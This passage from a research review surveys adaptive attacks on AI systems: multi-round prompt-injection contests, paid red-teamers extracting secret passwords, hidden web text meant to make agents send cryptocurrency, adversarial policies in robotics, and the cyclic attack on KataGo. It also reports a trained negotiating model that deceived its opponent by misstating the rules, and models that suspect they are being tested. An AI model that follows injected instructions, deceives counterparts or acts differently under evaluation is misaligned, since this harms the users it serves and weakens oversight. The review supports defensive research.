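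These rates are far below the 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached, and better models are only one possible reason. Franco's tree search was much smaller than an 800-query search, its attacker was a fairly small open model, and the judges were strict. Franco also studied jailbreaks, while most of the 800-query searches were for prompt injections.

### Does the attacker learn or just get more chances?

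An attacker with 15 attempts should do better than an attacker with one, even without learning anything. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tried to separate the effect of learning from the effect of extra attempts. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model does a job, such as assessing a vendor or drafting replies to customers, and an attacker controls part of the text it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. In each of the 945 contests, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the responses, while the defender started afresh each round.

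In the first round, attacks never succeeded against Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and succeeded in 1.0% of contests against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. The size of this increase partly reflects the choice of scenarios, which Jain and colleagues revised during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds.

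A smaller experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence that attackers learn from their earlier attempts. With 15 attempts, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, while those with no such record won none.

Most of what the attackers learned was specific to the model they attacked. Jain and colleagues resent the inputs from 62 successful contests unchanged. These inputs worked in 67% of trials against the original model but only 12% against the other two.

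Average rates also hid severe weaknesses to particular attacks. A larger test of selected scenarios used Opus 4.6 as the attacker and ran 60 contests per defender. As a defender, Opus 4.6 revealed a secret password in 38 contests, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini. When the attacker forged a message from someone in authority, Gemini accepted it in 47 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus 4.6 in none. An attacker who knows which model a company uses can choose the attack that works best on it, so the relevant rate for Gemini may be 78% rather than 17%.

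The defender's lack of memory helped the attacker. In another test, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defender started afresh and 17 of 54 when it remembered the earlier rounds. Memory offers less protection if an attacker can open a new session for every attempt, as many online services allow.

### Paid attackers against a specially trained model

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) measured in *IH-Challenge* how much training could help against human attackers. They trained GPT-5 Mini to follow OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy", which ranks the system's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and text from tools or web pages last. During training, another model wrote attacks, tested them on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised them. After training, GPT-5 Mini resisted 100% of the attacks in OpenAI's fixed prompt-injection test, up from 44%.

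To test whether this held against people, OpenAI paid 127 workers to attack the model. Each task had a bounty, usually $510, to be split among the workers who succeeded at it. In a typical task, the model had to keep a password secret or avoid certain words. Workers could revise their attacks as often as they liked.

| System | Attacker succeeded | Average attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
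| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with output monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

The output monitor is a second copy of the trained model that checks each answer for violations. Training and monitoring together cut successful attacks by about four-fifths, even though workers made more attempts. This is strong evidence that a defence can make adaptive attacks succeed less often. But the fixed test was still misleading, because it suggested that the trained model had no weaknesses left.

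The percentages are the share of individual workers who succeeded, each trying one of 19 types of task against one system. About 14 workers tried each type, so the share of task types that at least one worker broke must be at least as high, and is probably much higher. That share would be more comparable to the 100% that contestants achieved together in Nasr and colleagues' study.

Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished defender, which was kept fixed. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose throughout training. Adding the output monitor slowed the rise. The defender was therefore less robust against an attacker that kept learning than its initial resistance suggested.

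### Success by number of attempts

AI companies have begun to publish how success rates grow as attackers get more attempts. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection against an agent that operated a computer through its graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes.

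If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would pass 78.6% after about eight attempts and be close to 100% after 200. The measured success rate rises more slowly, which suggests that some targets fail within a few attempts while others resist many. The first-attempt rate is therefore a poor predictor of a persistent attacker's success, and companies need to measure success over many attempts directly.

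Later models did much better. According to The Decoder, the system card for Opus 5 reported no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios. In a broader prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, although the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

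These substantial improvements weaken any claim that adaptive attackers always win. But if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would rule out only success rates above about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. The Gray Swan figure also covers only 15 attempts rather than 200.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes tests weaker evidence of how they behave in real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this suspicion shaped a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models.

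### Do determined red teams overstate the danger?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing budgets because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how much computing that would take. Their figures suggest that breaking a defence often takes little effort, which weakens the objection that few real attackers would use so much computing. Where search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. In Franco's study, more than half of the successful tree searches on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded at the first step.

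The objection is stronger when it concerns information. Some of the searches received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, and contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Someone who hides instructions on a web page may never find out why an agent ignored them. Without a record of their attempts, Jain and colleagues' attackers won no contests, so a system could be considerably safer when attackers lack this feedback. The protection is weaker if the attacker can buy the product and practise on it first.

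Tests of a model alone also leave out the filters and monitoring that companies add in production. Franco did not include them, and notes that they would make attacks succeed less often in the real world. A company can also suspend an account after repeated attacks, which makes it harder to complete hundreds of attempts.

Other features of these tests make the danger look smaller than it is. Automated attackers miss attacks that people find, as the 29 shared scenarios showed. Jain and colleagues' attacking models sometimes refused to write attacks, whereas a criminal would not. Franco's judges saw only the answers that an automated scorer had already flagged, so any harmful answers the scorer missed went uncounted. Determined red teams therefore give a reasonable estimate of what a capable attacker could do with good feedback, but not of how many such attackers there are.

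### What attackers do on live websites

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and found 12,075 prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two other sources brought the total to about 15,400 injections.

Most of these injections were crude, and many were not attacks on the public. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common was an instruction to return random numbers. In the archive, website owners had placed about four-fifths of the injections on their own sites, often to protect their content or detect AI visitors. About 1,500 injections in the full collection were attempts to manipulate someone's reputation. When Khodayari and colleagues tested samples on 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time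 when given a page as plain text, and about 1% of the time or less when the page's structure was intact.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports similar findings. Most of the injections it found were pranks, advice to AI systems, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were unsophisticated attempts to steal data or delete files. Google found few signs that attackers were using the more advanced methods that researchers had published, but the number of malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

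These findings are good evidence that sophisticated injections were not widespread on the open web in early 2026, but poor evidence that agents can resist them. This is partly because both surveys began by searching for known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. The successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study often contained no such phrases, so the surveys would probably have missed them. The surveys also left out most social media, and no public archive includes private email and documents. In effect, the surveys counted mainly static attacks and then measured how well models resisted those.

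Even a perfect count of attacks would not measure robustness, because the number that succeed depends on how many people attack as well as how often each attack works. An agent that read a million of the archived pages at random would find injections on about eight. It could obey all of them and still seem reliable. If attacks are rare because they have not been worth the effort, the number can rise quickly once agents control more money or data, even if the agents are no more vulnerable than before. Google expects such a rise because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using AI to cut their costs.

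There are early signs that attackers are developing organised tools for prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several websites, which they took as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. They had not found any sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. By July 2026, the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In August, Underhill's (2026) *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents in this way.

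## How does a competing agent change the inputs a system faces?

When two AI agents negotiate, trade or play a game, each one's actions become part of the other's inputs. A buyer's agent reads the prices a seller's agent quotes, and those prices depend on what the buyer's agent did earlier. A rival can therefore use ordinary moves, without gibberish or hidden instructions, to lead a system into situations its training never covered.

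### How an opponent shapes what a system sees

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let π be the system's policy and ν the other agent's. In a Markov game, the standard model of such interactions, both agents act at each step. The current state s and their actions a and b then determine the probability of each next state s′, written T(s′ | s, a, b). T represents the rules of the game, or the physics of a simulated world. If dₜ(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t, then

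dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ dₜ(s) · π(a | s) · ν(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over all states and pairs of actions. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) gives the usual way to combine the steps into one distribution:

d(s; π, ν) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ · dₜ(s), where γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight.

Because ν appears in the first formula, replacing the opponent generally changes d even if π and T stay the same. The training distribution P is d with the training opponent, and the deployment distribution Q is d with the new one. If the new opponent chose its policy after studying the system, Q is an example of Q(f).

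Suppose a system plays rock-paper-scissors repeatedly and sees only the two moves from the previous round, which gives nine possible situations. If it trains against an opponent who always plays rock, it meets only the three in which the opponent's last move was rock. If its next opponent always plays scissors, it meets three different situations, and reweighting the training data can't make up for them because none of them occurred in training.

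Even data from expert play can leave a damaging gap. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, studied learning from a fixed set of recorded games. They looked for an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. With no opponent, records of the best policy can be enough to learn it. With an opponent, Cui and Du proved that records of equilibrium play are not enough. The data must also cover everything either player might do while the other keeps to the equilibrium. Their proof uses a game like this one, in which the numbers are the system's payoffs and the opponent wants them low:

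| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| System plays top | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| System plays bottom | 0 or 1 (no data) | 0.75 |

If the missing payoff is 0, the system should play top, which guarantees 0.25. If it is 1, the system should play bottom, which guarantees 0.75. Data on the other three outcomes can't reveal the missing payoff, no matter how much the system has. If it wrongly chooses bottom, it gets 0 when the opponent plays left.

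### Best response and exploitability

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let v(π, ν) be the system's expected payoff. The opponent's best response, b(π), is the policy that makes this payoff as low as possible. The value of the game, v*, is the most that any policy can guarantee: the maximum over π of the minimum over ν of v(π, ν). Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure a policy's weakness by how far it falls short of this guarantee:

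exploitability of π = v* − v(π, b(π)).

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the training population plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = +0.25 a game on average, the most any policy can earn against this population. An opponent who notices that the policy always plays paper will play scissors every time.

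| Policy | Payoff in training | Payoff against best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The better policy depends on how common prepared opponents are. If they appear in a share q of games, always playing paper earns 0.25(1 − q) − q on average, which is negative when q exceeds 20%. Training against the original population gives no information about q.

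Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, measured average winnings and the worst loss to any one opponent for 43 programs, mostly old competition entries, in matches of 1,000 rounds. The best program won 288 points a match on average and lost by no more than about four to any of the others. A good policy can therefore exploit weak opponents without losing much to any other member of a known population. Language models did worse on both measures. One with 70 billion parameters won 201 points on average but lost 46 to the opponent that beat it most heavily, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) reports an average win of 193 and a worst loss of 67 for Google's newer and smaller Gemma 3.

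Testing against a known population can also underestimate how badly a system can lose. On average, a program's toughest opponent among the 43 beat it by 316 points. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each program separately, the average losing margin rose to 420 points.

Researchers also train opponents this way to estimate exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. Timbers and colleagues explain that once the system's policy is fixed, its opponent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The estimate is a lower bound, since a better opponent may exist. They tested the method on a small poker game in which they could also calculate the exact answer. A trained agent lost only 0.72 points a game to a near-optimal program, but a perfectly prepared opponent could win about 2.4 points a game against it, slightly more than against an agent playing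 at random. The learned opponent achieved 93% of the available gain.

Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A chess program that loses to one brilliant line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting how much training the opponent needed.

### Opponents that win by lying on the ground

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) reported the first clear experiment of this kind in simulated robotics. The victims were agents controlling simulated robots. Other researchers had trained them by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it, rewarded only for winning. The blocker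 had no access to the runner's internal calculations and could affect what the runner observed only by moving its own body. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores and used less than 3% as many time steps as the runner's training.

The new blocker won 86% of races, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact between them.

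To test whether seeing the blocker caused these falls, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often each blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker but almost always beat the adversarial one. This is strong evidence that the adversary had won by producing confusing observations rather than by blocking well. Neither seeing the opponent nor ignoring it is best against both blockers. A runner that ignored its opponent in a random third of races would lose about 57% of the time to either blocker.

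The adversary had learned the particular unfamiliar positions that made the runner fall. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the falls, because blockers that moved at random or went limp were also unlike anything in the runner's training, but they won less than 1% of races. The random blocker pushed the runner's internal activity almost as far from normal as the adversary did.

The attack was weaker in other games. In a sumo contest, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than normal opponents did. It did poorly in a version with four-legged robots, where it had fewer joints it could use to influence what the victim saw.

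Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new adversary had to physically trip the runner, which suggests that retraining fixed the original confusion but not the runner's wider weakness.

### What competition adds to an ordinary attacker

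A rival profits from each error it finds in a system, so it has a constant incentive to look for more. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) demonstrates this incentive by asking Bing and Perplexity, two search engines that use language models, to recommend one of four fictitious products. Each product's web page could contain text designed to manipulate the choice. Each seller gained by adding such text, but when several did so, sellers as a group received fewer recommendations than if none had. Real competitors will presumably keep searching for errors as long as it is profitable. They would have some feedback to guide them, since *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) notes that sellers can usually observe their rankings, citations and traffic.

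The evidence that automated search can find attacks with relatively little time and computing comes from games. The robot attack took eight hours, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, beat a leading Go program with less than 14% of the computing used to train it. In both cases, the attacker could practise without limit against a frozen copy of the victim. Search may take much more time and computing against a commercial agent whose owner limits access or updates it often, so the claim that it would take little in real markets remains an inference.

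Experiments also show that successful tactics can spread. Human experts learned the Go attack and used it to beat several programs without a computer's help. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Some of their strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. But 95 of the attacks that succeeded against Qwen, an open model, worked on none of the closed models. None of these experiments tested whether competing AI agents copy tactics from one another, although it would be surprising if they couldn't.

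A system may also face several opponents that adapt at once. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected payoff can then change even if its own policy and the environment do not. This follows from the mathematics, but the size of the effect on commercial agents is unknown. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warns that groups of agents could divide the work of probing a target. The warning is mostly an inference. The closest experiment it cites combined a capable model that refused harmful tasks with a weaker, jailbroken one. Together they produced vulnerable code 43% of the time, versus less than 3% for either alone, but a single attacker directed both.

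Finally, a rival that finds a weakness in one agent may be able to use it against every agent built on the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that one adversarial prompt could make all of them fail at once, and that their agreement could then be mistaken for confirmation. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this risk by counting the fewest distinct attacks that together defeat a chosen share of a group of models, then dividing by the size of the group. If two attacks defeat 17 of 20 models, the score is 0.1. If each of the 17 needs its own attack, the score is 0.85.

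Groups of language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude scored lower than the models they started from, which demonstrates in the laboratory that models can share a weakness. However, most of the successful attacks in Jain and colleagues' contests failed when reused on another company's model, so models won't necessarily all fail together.

However, buying from different companies may not remove the problem. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and compared their responses after adjusting for the gap between price and true value. The adjusted responses were more similar among more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. In simulated markets made up entirely of such traders, showing every trader the same misleading commentary raised pricing errors to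 five to seven times the baseline.

### Competition without sabotage

A competitor chooses a policy that maximises its own payoff, while a saboteur chooses one that minimises the system's. In a zero-sum game these are the same policy, but in most negotiations both sides can gain, and a competitor harms the system only when doing so increases its own payoff.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studies competitors of this kind in a game about dividing coins. In each round, the two players hold different private hands from rock, paper and scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more coins in total than there are, the coins are split in proportion to their requests. Both do best over time by telling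 the truth and giving all the coins to whoever values them more.

Piche and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to maximise its own payoff against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one by making greedy proposals. It also sometimes misstated the rules, for example by saying that scissors beat rock, and the large model accepted this. A single training run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, gave a similar result. The game allowed any message, so a filter for forbidden actions would not have caught these deceptive statements.

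Such behaviour can arise without anyone designing an attack. When Piche and colleagues trained models against copies of themselves, rewarding each only for its own payoff, the models became greedy in every game tested. In the coin game, two cooperative agents earned about 50 points each per round. When a cooperative agent met a greedy one, its score fell by about two-thirds to 17.5, while the greedy agent earned 51, only slightly more than agents earned by cooperating with each other.

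An agent can make greed less rewarding for its opponents than cooperation. Piche and colleagues used a different training method to produce agents that cooperate with cooperative partners and retaliate against greedy ones. New opponents trained to exploit these agents learned to cooperate instead, because cooperating earned them higher rewards. The method is not yet reliable. Two of its eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three runs on a model from another family failed.

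## Does self-play prepare an agent for new opponents?

Self-play can leave an agent with weaknesses that new opponents can exploit, even though its training opponent improves as fast as it does. Go is a good test because its rules are fixed, one player wins only if the other loses, and self-play has produced programs stronger than any person. Researchers have trained opponents that beat these programs most of the time, although human amateurs can beat the same opponents. Defences made later attacks harder but did not stop them.

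### Self-play in theory and in practice

The simplest form of self-play trains each version of an agent to beat the one before it. In rock-paper-scissors, this repeats a cycle in which paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors, and every version is fully exploitable. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, breaks the cycle by having each player reply to the opponent's whole record instead of its latest move. Against a record of ten rocks, paper is the best reply until the record also contains more than 20 papers, when scissors becomes the best reply. As the record grows, these swings shrink relative to it, and the mix of moves approaches a third each, which nobody can exploit. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that idealised self-play converges to an equilibrium, which in a two-player zero-sum game means an exploitability of zero.

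The idealised player finds the best reply exactly, which requires knowing the value of every position. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Volunteers have generated about 106 million training games for the program KataGo in its current run, according to KataGo's website. At a few hundred positions a game, that is tens of billions of positions. KataGo has to judge almost all others by their resemblance to these.

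The agent's own style also determines which positions it learns from. Self-play trains it on d(s; π, π), the positions that arise when its policy π plays against itself. KataGo's training adds variety with handicap games and randomised settings, but the same network still plays both sides. If an agent's style rarely leads to a certain kind of position, the agent learns little about such positions, however long it trains. A new opponent may be able to bring about such a position in every game.

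Before the attack on KataGo, researchers had a reason to think this wouldn't matter much for strong players. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and others that games such as Go become less like rock-paper-scissors as skill increases. If so, a program that beats the best humans should also beat anyone ordinary players can beat.

### How the attack on KataGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

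KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that he named it after kata, the martial-arts routines that people practise alone. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. KataGo searches ahead by trying promising moves and judging the positions that follow. Researchers measure this search in visits per move, and each visit adds roughly one position. The network plays better with search than alone, so games played with search give it better moves to imitate, and the improved network then makes the search stronger.

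Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of 2022. They estimate that it played at the level of a top-100 European player with no search, and much better than any human with 4,096 visits per move. They trained their attacker in four steps:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it.
2. They gave the attacker an untrained network and had it play against the frozen copy. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
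3. They changed how the attacker searched. A self-play program predicts its opponent's replies by asking what it would play itself. The attacker instead queried KataGo's network whenever the search reached KataGo's turn.
4. They started with an early, weak version of KataGo, since a new network would lose every game to a strong one. As the attacker's win rate rose, they moved on to later versions and then gave KataGo more search.

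The first attacker exploited the scoring rules used for computer Go. It tricked KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead on points, then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute that KataGo had used. When Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

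The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the second attacker found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the attack. The attacker gets KataGo to surround one of the attacker's own groups, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, then encircles the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as any amateur would, but it typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and often lowered the estimate only one move before losing the ring.

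This "cyclic" attacker used only 600 visits per move. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, 82% of 50 games against KataGo with a million, and 72% of 50 games against KataGo with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer. Fifty games is a small sample, so the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search helped KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence.

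The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker plays Go poorly and loses to most amateurs. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki's argument may still hold for players trying to play well in general, but it does not mean a program is safe from an opponent built to exploit it.

Other networks shared the weakness. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the human experts who learned the attack, a member of the team, beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 visits. He also beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server after giving it nine extra stones at the start. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, when KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.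 The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), attributes his win in the deciding game to steady territorial play.

### Three attempts at a defence

A defence looked feasible because the attack was so consistent, an expert could explain it to a novice in a few minutes, and nobody had designed KataGo to resist it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each defended program. The attackers always used 600 visits per move. The table gives the results for cyclic attacks.

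| Program | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on known attack positions | Fine-tuned | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on known attack positions | Fine-tuned | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
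| KataGo May 2024, trained on more positions | Fine-tuned again | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on more positions | Fine-tuned again | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
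| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer program | Fine-tuned | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the compute used to train any earlier attacker that the new one started from. The original attacker's share is 10% here, not the 14% Wang and colleagues reported, because Tseng and colleagues give a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo.

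Wu had introduced the first defence. From December 2022, he started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same with later networks and report that fine-tuning raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%. They give the 92% figure without a search budget, and the table shows how much lower the rate was when KataGo searched more.

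They also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attackers to the training data. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero at 512. Tseng and colleagues then further trained the attacker that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned a year earlier, this time against the May network. This produced the attacker that won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The extra training took 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the computing used to train KataGo. Once someone has a working attack, adapting it to a new defence can therefore take much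 less computing than the shares in the table suggest.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo until it could beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker until it could beat the new KataGo or used up its computing budget. During KataGo's training, 18% of its games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. By the end, with a moderate amount of search, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against.

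The ninth-round attacker could still beat the hardened KataGo, and so could a fresh one. The fresh attacker started from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack, and never played the intermediate defenders. It still learned another cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, well above the level at which KataGo surpasses humans. At 4,096 visits it won 4%, and further training did not help. The nine rounds of defence had therefore helped, because the original attacker, once it could beat the undefended program at low search, had quickly learned to beat it at high search too. The defence also weakened KataGo against its earlier self. When both had 4,096 visits, the 2022 version won 66% of games against the hardened one.

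The third defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, whose layers can relate any two points on the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. A fine-tuned attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, and even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

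This is good evidence that convolution is not the sole cause of the weakness, but the attack took a lot of computing. Fine-tuning the attacker alone used nearly three-quarters as much as training the transformer program, which had relatively little training. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack.

### Why the weakness keeps returning

One explanation is that self-play is too narrow. Cyclic groups are rare in KataGo's games against itself, as a KataGo developer confirms in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the three defences. Tseng and colleagues suspect that a program has little reason to explore when its opponent has the same strength and reasoning, so it can settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails elsewhere. In support of this, the weakness is shared by programs from several developers and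 by the transformer, which learned only from its own games.

These comparisons can't separate self-play from neural networks in general, because all the programs use both. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and examined it on 24 games from the original cyclic attacker. They estimated that the attack had a 70% chance of succeeding. Self-play is therefore probably not necessary to produce the weakness. Any training data with few cyclic groups may be enough, and human games presumably contain few of them too.

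Adding cyclic positions failed to fix the problem, and rarity doesn't explain why. A better explanation is that the network generalises poorly from one cyclic position to another. The developer's comment lists some of the differences between them: the size of the ring, whether it has a secure space inside it, how many empty points each group has next to it, and whether there is a further ring within. There are too many combinations to cover one by one. An attacker needs only one that works and has little reason to look for others after finding it, so each round of training shows the defender a small and somewhat arbitrary sample.

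The nine-round experiment supports this account. Its attackers differed mainly in the shape and position of the groups involved, and humans found all the variants about equally easy to handle. Wu likewise says in the Go Magic interview that people usually grasp the idea after a few examples, while a network needs examples of nearly every combination.

The gift attack seems to have a similar origin. According to the developer, the shape occurs in ordinary games, but the rule against repetition almost never matters there. KataGo's estimates for these positions did not change when he changed the rule. The network had apparently learned that the shape was harmless, which was nearly always true. Search corrects this mistake more easily than the cyclic one, because the loss follows within two or three moves.

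Together, the two explanations account for most of the results. The network makes errors in positions it rarely saw during training, and because it generalises poorly, similar errors survive after it trains on examples. Training against a varied population of opponents should help if narrow experience is the larger problem. Wang's and Tseng's teams both recommend trying such methods, though neither tested them on Go. If poor generalisation is the larger problem, more varied opponents will reduce the number of errors without removing the cause.

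### Has anything changed since 2024?

Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of cyclic positions it used to get wrong, but that some combinations still defeat it and the underlying problem remains unsolved. Ju and colleagues report that the attack's estimated success on the 24 games fell from 70% to 24% when they mixed transformer layers with convolutional ones. But these games came from an attacker trained against KataGo, so this was a static test, like the ones the first two defences passed before new attackers beat them.

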